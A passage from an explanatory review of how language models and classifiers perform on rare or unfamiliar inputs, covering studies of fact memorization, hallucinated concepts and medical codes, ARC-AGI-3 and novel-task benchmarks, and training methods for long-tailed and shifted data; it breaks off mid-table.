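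The larger limitation is that every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they assemble training data. Even a page with few visitors may have been in the training set several times, and other sites may have copied it. The finding that models encode nearly all rare facts therefore may not extend to a fact that appears once on a village website. The finding also does not conflict with the singleton bound on hallucination, which concerns facts absent from the training data.

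### Alternative names and conflicting accounts

A model's answer to a factual question can depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about 14,672 facts using both the subject's usual name and alternatives, such as a birth name, an abbreviation or a common misspelling. The open model Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms.

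All 13 models sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. Small spelling differences did the least harm, while initials were especially difficult. Sometimes models answered correctly with the alternative name but not with the usual one. In models with public training data, accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used, but the total frequency of all the person's names often helped to predict it too. Counting a single name can therefore make a fact look rarer than it was in training, but counting all the names can miss questions that the model will get wrong. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording a question, so the name seems to matter more than the phrasing around it.

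Sources may also disagree about a fact. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 such disagreements from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, then confirmed that independent sources supported each account. Some pages, for example, give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions, gave only one on 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%.

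Pan and colleagues counted the documents that supported each account. Answers included both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one. When more documents supported the dominant account, there were mainly fewer complete failures and more one-sided answers. A model can thus give the common version of a fact and leave out a rare one, and an ordinary test with a single right answer would not detect the omission.

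The counts came from a public web collection, not the models' own training data, which developers mostly keep secret. An omission also doesn't prove that the model lacked the second account. In two cases Pan and colleagues describe, a model gave both accounts when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other. If one of the accounts is a mistaken birth date, omitting it might be the better answer.

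### Concepts with a count of zero

Concepts that do not exist are the extreme end of the long tail, and a model asked about one should abstain. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 plausible but non-existent concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those with no exact match in a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and counted any answer that did not abstain as a hallucination.

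Across the six models that took the full test, the hallucination rate was 16.2% on questions about whether a concept existed and 33.4% on questions about what it meant. The difference was larger for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, which hallucinated on 6.3% of questions about whether invented technical terms existed and 41.6% of questions about what they meant. Models are evidently less likely to abstain when a question assumes the concept exists. These tests did not use web search, which often helps commercial assistants abstain when it finds nothing.

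Jung and Gonen propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Across combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the collection, but only 0.31 with those on common concepts.

This supports using invented concepts to predict when a model will abstain on rare ones. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the ideal model would abstain on every invented concept but answer questions about rare real ones. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models, at 7.3%, but it was among those that abstained more often on common concepts, so its low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

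### Medical codes and the choice of what to count

One recent result seems to contradict the link between rarity and error. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three models phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was only −0.039, so frequency explained about 0.15% of the variation.

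Born and colleagues estimated the frequencies by running a commercial program on 100,000 discharge summaries, not by counting in the models' training data. Such summaries show how common a condition or test is in hospitals, but not how often a model has seen its code. For example, doctors write "MCV", the abbreviation for a routine measurement of red blood cells, without adding its SNOMED code. MCV and similar blood-test abbreviations are familiar in hospital notes, yet they were among the phrases that most often led to invented codes.

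The choice of statistic may also hide part of the relation between frequency and error rate. Born and colleagues describe correlating the frequencies themselves and don't mention taking logarithms. If 10,000 concepts followed Zipf's law and the error rate fell exactly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, the correlation with raw frequency would be only about −0.30. That is much stronger than −0.039, so the choice of statistic can't be the whole explanation. Most concepts also appeared only a few times in the test, which makes their individual error rates noisy and could weaken the correlation further.

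An earlier study counted the codes themselves. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on two other vocabularies, one for symptoms and physical features and one for parts of cells. They searched PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, for both the terms and their codes:

| Vocabulary | Average count of a term | Average count of its code | GPT-4o accuracy |
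|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and physical features | 30,903 | 1.1 | 8.8% |
| Parts of cells | 3,962 | 9.9 | 17.8% |

The models were less accurate on the vocabulary with the more familiar words, because its codes were rarer. The two vocabularies differ in other ways too, but within each one the models were also less accurate on rarer codes. For terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease or protein in the standard databases, the models gave the right code less than 1% of the time.

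Born and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that frequency in training is unimportant. It does show that a hospital can't assume a model will code a condition correctly just because the condition is common. (The team works for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system and whose software supplied many of the test labels. This affects the accuracy comparisons more than the count of invented codes, which anyone can check against the official list.)

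Even the right count does not always predict accuracy. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024), how often a code appeared strongly predicted whether GPT-4 could supply it for a symptom, cell part or protein. But GPT-4 matched proteins to their gene symbols with 95% accuracy, whether the symbols were common or rare. The paper attributes this to gene symbols being so widespread in the literature that they have come to work like ordinary words.

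## Tests of frontier models on unfamiliar tasks

The developers of the strongest models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot count the relevant training examples. To test whether unfamiliarity alone makes such a model fail, they have to give it tasks that its training is unlikely to have covered. They can alter a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong, invent new puzzles, or pose problems that nobody has solved.

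In each of these tests, researchers can only infer that the task is unfamiliar to the model. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which used altered problems, acknowledges having no information about how developers trained the closed models it tested. The inventor of a puzzle knows that it is new to the public, but not whether a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar ones. If a problem is unsolved, researchers can be fairly sure that the training data didn't contain the answer, though it may have contained many examples of the methods needed to find it.

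### Altered versions of familiar problems

*Reasoning or Reciting?* tested models on familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as arithmetic in another number base. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned how carrying works needs only a small adjustment, but one that has mostly memorized base-10 sums will struggle.

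Across 11 such tasks, models including GPT-4 did substantially worse on the altered versions, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the new condition but still lost accuracy, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain its results. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that the models often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer easily. That seems right, but most people would also make more mistakes when adding in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't mean that a solver lacks a general grasp of addition.

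*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that because language models learn by predicting text, they should be better at producing common text than rare text, even when the task is mechanical. One of its tests uses rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

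*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered school mathematics problems. Changing only the numbers lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered it more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. This failure may be better described as reliance on a shortcut than as unfamiliarity. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so using all of them usually works, but it fails when a number is irrelevant.

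All these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. Repeating the tests on a current model would be less informative, because the problems have been public for years and may now be in the training data. Progress is better tracked with a series of tests whose makers replace each test as models master it.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve kinds of puzzles it has not practised. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

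ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took when they first played the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

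The table combines results from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, with the standard-setup scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
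| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. The best score at launch was 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their attempts and found that the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. In some attempts, they reached the right hypothesis and then abandoned it. By July the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 7.8%, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

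Part of the explanation was the software around the model. According to The Decoder, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of cutting it off. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first.

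The effect of memory was even clearer in the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore come from lost working memory rather than unfamiliarity. But memory was not the only factor, because OpenAI's best score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

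GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it.

This rise may have occurred because the models became better at learning new rules, or because developers trained them on many games of the same type. The scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions, but it does publish other games in the same format. Training on similar puzzles helped with earlier versions. Winners of the 2025 contest trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%. Outsiders cannot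 tell how much each explanation contributes without knowing what the developers trained on.

Less capable models still do badly when the format changes, even if they score well on earlier tests. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are longer than the puzzles in the first two tests and require exploration, so unfamiliarity may be only part of the cause.

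ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematics offers harder tests of novelty. In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts reporting solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

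Other results that year concerned some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Faisal lists OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force, and Levent Alpöge's proof, working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had also used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat cases from their training data. Overlooked papers may already contain solutions to a few of the 372 problems, but that can't explain the solutions to the famous ones.

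OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, even counting partial progress as success, so these results do not show that a model will be reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A pedestrian detector that was right 9% of the time in unfamiliar weather would be useless. The same rate is remarkable in mathematics, where a failed attempt does little harm and people or software can check a proof before anyone relies on it. The proofs do need checking, since OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

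A checker also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 9% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

1 − 0.91¹⁶ ≈ 78%

A user with a checker can pick out the correct attempt, but choosing at random from the 16 answers gives a 9% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt. Real attempts at the same problem tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller than it would be if they were independent. In mathematics, a model can get credit for its best attempt, while most deployed systems have to act on their first.

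A new theorem may also need only familiar techniques in a new combination. The model cannot have memorised the proof, but if its training data contain those techniques many times, the problem is still close to what it has practised. The 2026 proofs do not show how much this matters, because nobody outside the companies can vary the training data and check which proofs the models can no longer produce.

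### Tracing discoveries to training data

Researchers can control the training data of smaller open models. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of singletons in the training set and counted how many new materials a model could identify.

Their theory starts from the singleton bound on hallucination. An earlier version of that argument treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no chance of a correct guess. Science has more structure than birthdays do, so Uzunoglu and colleagues add a *frontier*: unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. If each statement on the frontier is true with a probability between α and β, then

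α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected frontier hallucinations ≤ β / (1 − β)

With α at 10% and β at 50%, the model produces between one and nine hallucinations for each discovery. A second result caps the share of the model's output that consists of discoveries:

expected discoveries ≤ β × (s + δ + sampling error)

Here s and δ have the same meanings as in the hallucination bound. A higher singleton rate therefore allows more discoveries, but by the first result it also brings more hallucinations.

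To test this, the team trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on a November 2024 snapshot of a materials database and tested them on materials added by September 2025. The model had to produce a material's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed. The team made training sets of equal size with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, where a singleton is a set of elements that appears in only one training example. It ran a similar experiment on DNA, in which the model had to find the single edit that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

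Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate in both fields and both models. More reasoning increased the number of discoveries but did not remove the trend. Hallucinations rose too when the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training data. When the team repeated the training examples three or five times, calibration worsened at high singleton rates and the benefit of singletons disappeared.

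More singletons usually mean more variety, which might be what increases discoveries. The team therefore built further sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 sets of elements, and discoveries still rose with the singleton rate. This control is useful but incomplete, because raising the singleton rate also gives some sets of elements more examples. At a rate of zero, each set has two examples. At 40%, 4,000 sets have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. The improvement could come partly from the sets with six examples, which let the model learn how the same elements form different materials.

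In the test most relevant to mathematics, models were trained in one field and tested in another. Models trained only on DNA made far fewer discoveries in materials, and the singleton rate of the DNA data made no difference. When the training data also included materials, more DNA singletons generally helped. The best mixed models slightly outperformed one trained on materials alone, though the mixed models had seen twice as many examples in that stage of training.

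In this experiment, a model needed training in a field to make discoveries there. That is only indirect evidence that AI proofs depend on techniques well represented in the training data. The models were small, none of the fields was mathematics, and the team controlled only the additional training, not the much larger body of text the models had learned from first. The team also counted a discovery only if the model's answer exactly matched the recorded one, so a different material with the right properties would have counted as a failure.

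### Varied paid work

Freelance projects are less unusual than open conjectures but much closer to the work employers might give an AI system. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 of them in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

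The best agent scored 2.5% on the test that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Import AI (2026) reports that the best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name. On 240 projects, the number of acceptable results rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months.

Success on new puzzles did not guarantee success on this work. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved, but about 21% on the index in Anthropic's comparison. Even the best model fell short of the professional standard on 59% of the projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so real jobs may be harder still.

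These failures need not come from unfamiliarity. A 25-hour animation project gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and a client may reject the work over one visible flaw, even if the training data contained many similar projects.

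## Trials of training methods for rare cases

To do better on rare cases than average-loss training does, researchers have changed how often the model sees such cases, how much errors on them count, how the model turns features into answers, and which data it learns from. Most trials use image classifiers far smaller than current frontier models. They are good evidence of how a method works, but weaker evidence of how much it would help a large model trained on web-scale data.

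### Resampling rare classes

The simplest remedy is *resampling*, which shows the model rare classes more often. If class j has n_j training cases, the probability that the next case shown comes from class j is

p_j = n_j^q / Σ n_i^q

With q = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and with q = 0 every class appears equally often. Suppose one class has 9,900 examples and another has 100. The rare class supplies 1% of the examples shown when q is 1, 9% when q is ½, and 50% when q is 0. When q is 0, the model sees each rare example 99 times as often as each common one, so the rare ones are easy to memorise.

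Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, compared these settings on ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class. The test set has the same number of images in every class. A network's earlier layers turn an image into features, and its last layer turns the features into a score for each class. Kang and colleagues also tried training in two stages. They trained the whole network with ordinary sampling, then froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last layer with equal sampling of classes.

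| Training method | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Square-root sampling (q = ½) | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Equal sampling (q = 0) | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradual move from ordinary to equal | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary, then retrain the last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
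| Ordinary, then retrain the whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Retraining the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the rarest classes without any new images. The network had evidently learned features that distinguish many rare classes, but its last layer favoured the common ones. Retraining the features as well made the results worse for every group of classes, perhaps because repeated training on a handful of rare images fitted the features to their incidental details. Even with the best method, accuracy on the rarest classes was less than half that on the common ones, so the last layer was only part of the problem.

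The improvement in the last column depends on the test set being balanced. If 80% of images in use came from the common classes, 18% from the middle group and 2% from the rarest, ordinary sampling would be right on 59.6% of images and last-layer retraining on 58.1%. A developer who cares about every class equally should still prefer last-layer retraining.

Raising accuracy on rare classes can lower it on common ones. Kang and colleagues tested a model on a long-tailed set of photographs of places after rescaling the weights in its last layer, which tend to be larger for common classes. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 8.2% to 31.8%, while accuracy on the common ones fell from 45.7% to 37.8%.

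### Reweighting and logit adjustment

*Reweighting* does not change the sampling, but multiplies the loss on each case by 1/π_y, where π_y is the share of training cases in class y. Up to a constant, this is the importance weight for a shift to equally common classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that it has the same weakness as other importance weights in a network that can fit all its training data. If the network already gives the right answer to a rare training case a probability of 99.99%, the loss on that case is 0.0001, and a weight of 100 raises it only to 0.01. The boundary between the classes therefore stays close to the few rare training cases, and new rare cases fall on the wrong side.

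*Logit adjustment* changes the scores instead. A logit is the score f_y(x) that a network gives to class y before it converts its scores into probabilities. The method picks the class with the highest value of

f_y(x) − τ × ln π_y

where τ sets the strength of the correction. The reasoning starts from the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates in the separate classes. By Bayes' rule, P(y∣x) is proportional to P(y) × P(x∣y). If every class matters equally, the factor P(y) should drop out, and the best answer is the class under which the input is most likely. Dividing the model's probability for each class by the class's frequency removes that factor, and subtracting ln π_y from the score does the same thing on a logarithmic scale.

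Suppose two classes have frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, and the model gives an input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of belonging to them. Dividing each probability by the class's frequency gives 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91 for the common class and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the rare one, so the rare class is chosen, with a score 11 times higher. The model's probability for the rare class is low, but it is ten times the probability that an input picked at random belongs to that class.

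Although that answer is right under the balanced error, it may not suit the user. If the rare class makes up 1% of cases in use and the model's probabilities are accurate, answering "rare" on such inputs is wrong nine times out of ten. That many false alarms might be acceptable in a screening test for a dangerous disease, but probably not in a filter that blocks card payments.

A developer can make this correction after training, so it does not matter that the training loss is near zero. Menon and colleagues also build it into training with the loss

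ln[1 + Σ (π_y′ / π_y)^τ × e^(f_y′ − f_y)]

where y is the right class and the sum runs over all the others. With τ = 1 and frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, a rare case must beat the common class by an extra ln 99, or about 4.6 points of score, to reach the same loss as it would without the correction. This pushes the boundary away from the rare class.

The theory needs accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't give, so developers usually have to tune τ. It also assumes label shift, meaning that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for the tail, because a few training images of a class rarely show how much it will vary in use.

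Combining resampling with logit adjustment can overcorrect for class imbalance. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the two methods on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has 100 times as many images as its rarest, together with an augmentation method that gives rare objects new backgrounds. With resampling, accuracy was 64.3% on the common classes and 18.2% on the rarest. With logit adjustment, it was 62.4% and 26.1%. With both, it was 48.7% and 31.4%, and overall accuracy was the lowest of the three. A model trained on equally sampled classes already behaves as if they were equally common, so logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of the original class frequencies, corrects for the same imbalance a second time.

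The class frequencies a model learns can differ from those in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned frequencies by averaging the probability the model gives to each class, then divides each predicted probability by the average for its class. Adding this correction to earlier methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist, a naturally long-tailed collection of species photographs.

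### Rare animals at new cameras

These corrections address class frequencies, but in use a rare class often also looks different. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, tested what happens then. Their source is 3.7 million wildlife-camera images of 48 kinds of animal, more than half of them domestic cows. They capped every class at 100,000 images and compared plain average-loss training with three alternatives:

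- Focal loss multiplies the loss on each case by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so easy cases count for less.
- Weighted loss counts errors on rare classes more heavily.
- Margin loss requires the right answer to win by a larger margin when its class is rare. In the standard version, the margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), so a class with 10,000 times fewer images gets a margin ten times as large.

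The figures below are for models trained with a schedule that reduced the size of the training steps whenever progress stalled.

| Loss | Ordinary test | ENA cameras | Caltech cameras | Missouri cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.34% | 48.27% | 62.09% | 31.91% |
| Focal | 99.31% | 49.78% | 62.99% | 22.45% |
| Weighted | 99.35% | 51.20% | 63.66% | 32.71% |
| Margin | 99.40% | 52.55% | 63.75% | 35.71% |

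The methods scored almost the same on the ordinary test. Cameras take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and a random split puts some of each burst in training and some in the test. On the three other collections, accuracy fell by between 36 and 77 points, and the choice of loss made more difference than it had on the ordinary test. On the ENA images, the schedule mattered more than the loss. The schedule alone raised the accuracy of plain training from 38.27% to 48.27%, and switching to margin loss added another 4 points.

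On the ENA images, even the margin-loss model recognised none of the 427 wild turkey pictures or the 63 horse pictures. It labelled about three quarters of the horses as cows or red deer. The training pictures of horses were often blurred or partly hidden, while many of the new ones were infrared shots taken at night, and reweighting the training images cannot add views they lack.

The same model recognised only 0.05% of the wild boar in Missouri, although wild boar was one of the common classes in training, so rarity was not the only cause. Liu and Burghardt suggest that methods for rare classes narrow the boundaries of common ones, and that the model then fails to recognise the common classes when their appearance changes. The Missouri results only partly support this. Without the schedule, focal and weighted loss did much worse there than plain training (15.49% and 24.53% against 33.50%),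 but margin loss did better, at 38.95%.

### When the groups are known

Class frequencies say nothing about waterbirds on land, since "waterbird" is not an especially rare label. If developers know which groups matter and have labelled them, they can use *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise

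max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Suppose one model makes errors on 1% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, and another makes errors on 4% of common cases and 15% of rare ones. If 5% of cases are rare, their average error rates are 2.95% and 4.55%. If error rate is used in place of loss, the first model is better under the average-loss objective and the second is better under the group DRO objective.

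The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. It has the same problem as reweighting, because once a network has fitted every training case, no group has a high loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large parameters or stopped training early. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because models generalise worse on small groups. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, as for the largest.

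*Last-layer retraining*, also called deep feature reweighting, applies the finding about rare classes to groups. The developer trains a network as usual, collects a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, and retrains only the last layer on it. The assumption is that the network has learned the shape of the bird as well as the background but gives the background too much weight. According to Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the method's inventors matched group DRO with a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training set. They recommended using images for this set that the network had not trained on.

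Both methods protect only the groups on the developer's list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division into groups contains at least one group whose omission limits group DRO. Either plain training already solves the incomplete problem equally well, or some solution to that problem serves the omitted group worse than plain training does. The theorem doesn't show that harm is common, and in their trials group DRO often helped even with an incomplete list. On chest X-rays, they labelled patients by race but measured accuracy for every combination of race and gender. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 69.6%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%.

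Retraining the last layer with equal sampling of classes, and no race labels in training, reached 71.1% on the same test, so the race labels may not explain the improvement. Much of the weakness was probably due to class imbalance.

### When the groups are unknown

*Just Train Twice* proposes a way to find the neglected cases automatically. The developer trains a first model briefly, collects the training cases it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data with those cases repeated many times. After brief training on Waterbirds, a network mostly relies on the background, so its errors should be roughly the 240 images in which the background doesn't match the bird. If each appeared about 19 times, the background would match the bird in only half the training examples and would no longer be a useful shortcut.

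The first model's errors also include mislabelled images, which the second model then sees many times too. The developer has to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors, and the usual way to decide is to compare worst-group accuracy on validation cases with group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues compared results with and without such labels. All the networks in this table started from features learned on ImageNet:

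| Method | Group labels for tuning? | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| MARLA | No | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| MARLA | Yes | 90.7% | 85.0% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice scored 2 points higher than plain training on Waterbirds and 9 points lower on CelebA. Its results with labels come from the original paper and those without labels from a rerun, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap between them. But the method did even worse on a registry of heart patients, where its worst-group accuracy without group labels was 67.2%, compared with 93.3% for plain training.

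MARLA is Gourabathina and colleagues' own method. It takes cases held out from the first round of training and gives more weight to those where the model gave the right answer a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the model's features along which those cases vary most, and corrects the scores only along them. Without this restriction, a version that could change the whole last layer reached only 82.0% on Waterbirds. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets without group labels. However, it cannot restore features that the network never learned, and mislabelled cases can also distort its corrections.

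### Several domains, and the value of tuning

With data from several hospitals or cameras, a developer can look for features that work the same way in all of them. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for features Φ and a classifier w that minimise

Σ R_e(w, Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every domain e

where R_e is the average loss in domain e. Suppose that the background matches the bird in 95% of one region's photographs and 80% of another's. The best weight for the background is then ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 in the first region and ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4 in the second. No single classifier is best for both, which rules the background out, while the shape of the bird passes because it means the same thing everywhere. The test needs domains that differ in the shortcut. If the background matched 95% of the time in both regions, it would pass as well.

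Trials of the method have given mixed results. In Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison on chest X-rays with race labels, it reached 71.4% in the worst group, slightly above group DRO. On the heart registry, where training used no group labels and only patients' ages were available for tuning, it scored 44.8%, while plain training scored 91.1%.

Some of the apparent benefit of specialised methods comes from weak baselines. If a researcher tunes a new method at length but runs the baseline with default settings, part of the measured improvement comes from the tuning. DomainBed, a set of domain-shift tests by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, tunes every method in the same way. In those tests, carefully tuned average-loss training matched the specialised methods. Delzer and Bender describe several later benchmarks with similarly mixed results.

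Like the wildlife results, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a routine setting can matter. The researchers varied the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, on datasets with a built-in shortcut, such as digits whose colour usually matches their value. Larger steps made ordinary training rely less on the shortcut. They attribute this to confident errors on the images that contradict the shortcut. If a trial sets the baseline's learning rate too low, a new method could appear to produce a gain that ordinary training would have achieved with a higher rate.

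### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y∣x) directly and can stop learning once it can predict the class from the background. A *generative classifier* learns P(x∣y), what the inputs in each class look like, and then uses Bayes' rule to pick the class with the highest P(x∣y) × P(y). To model a picture of a waterbird, it must account for the bird as well as the water.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify an image, they added noise to it, used the model to remove the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a token for the class at the start of each passage and chose the class that made the passage most probable. They trained every model from scratch and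 chose settings without group labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, average-loss | Ordinary test, generative | Shifted test, average-loss | Shifted test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
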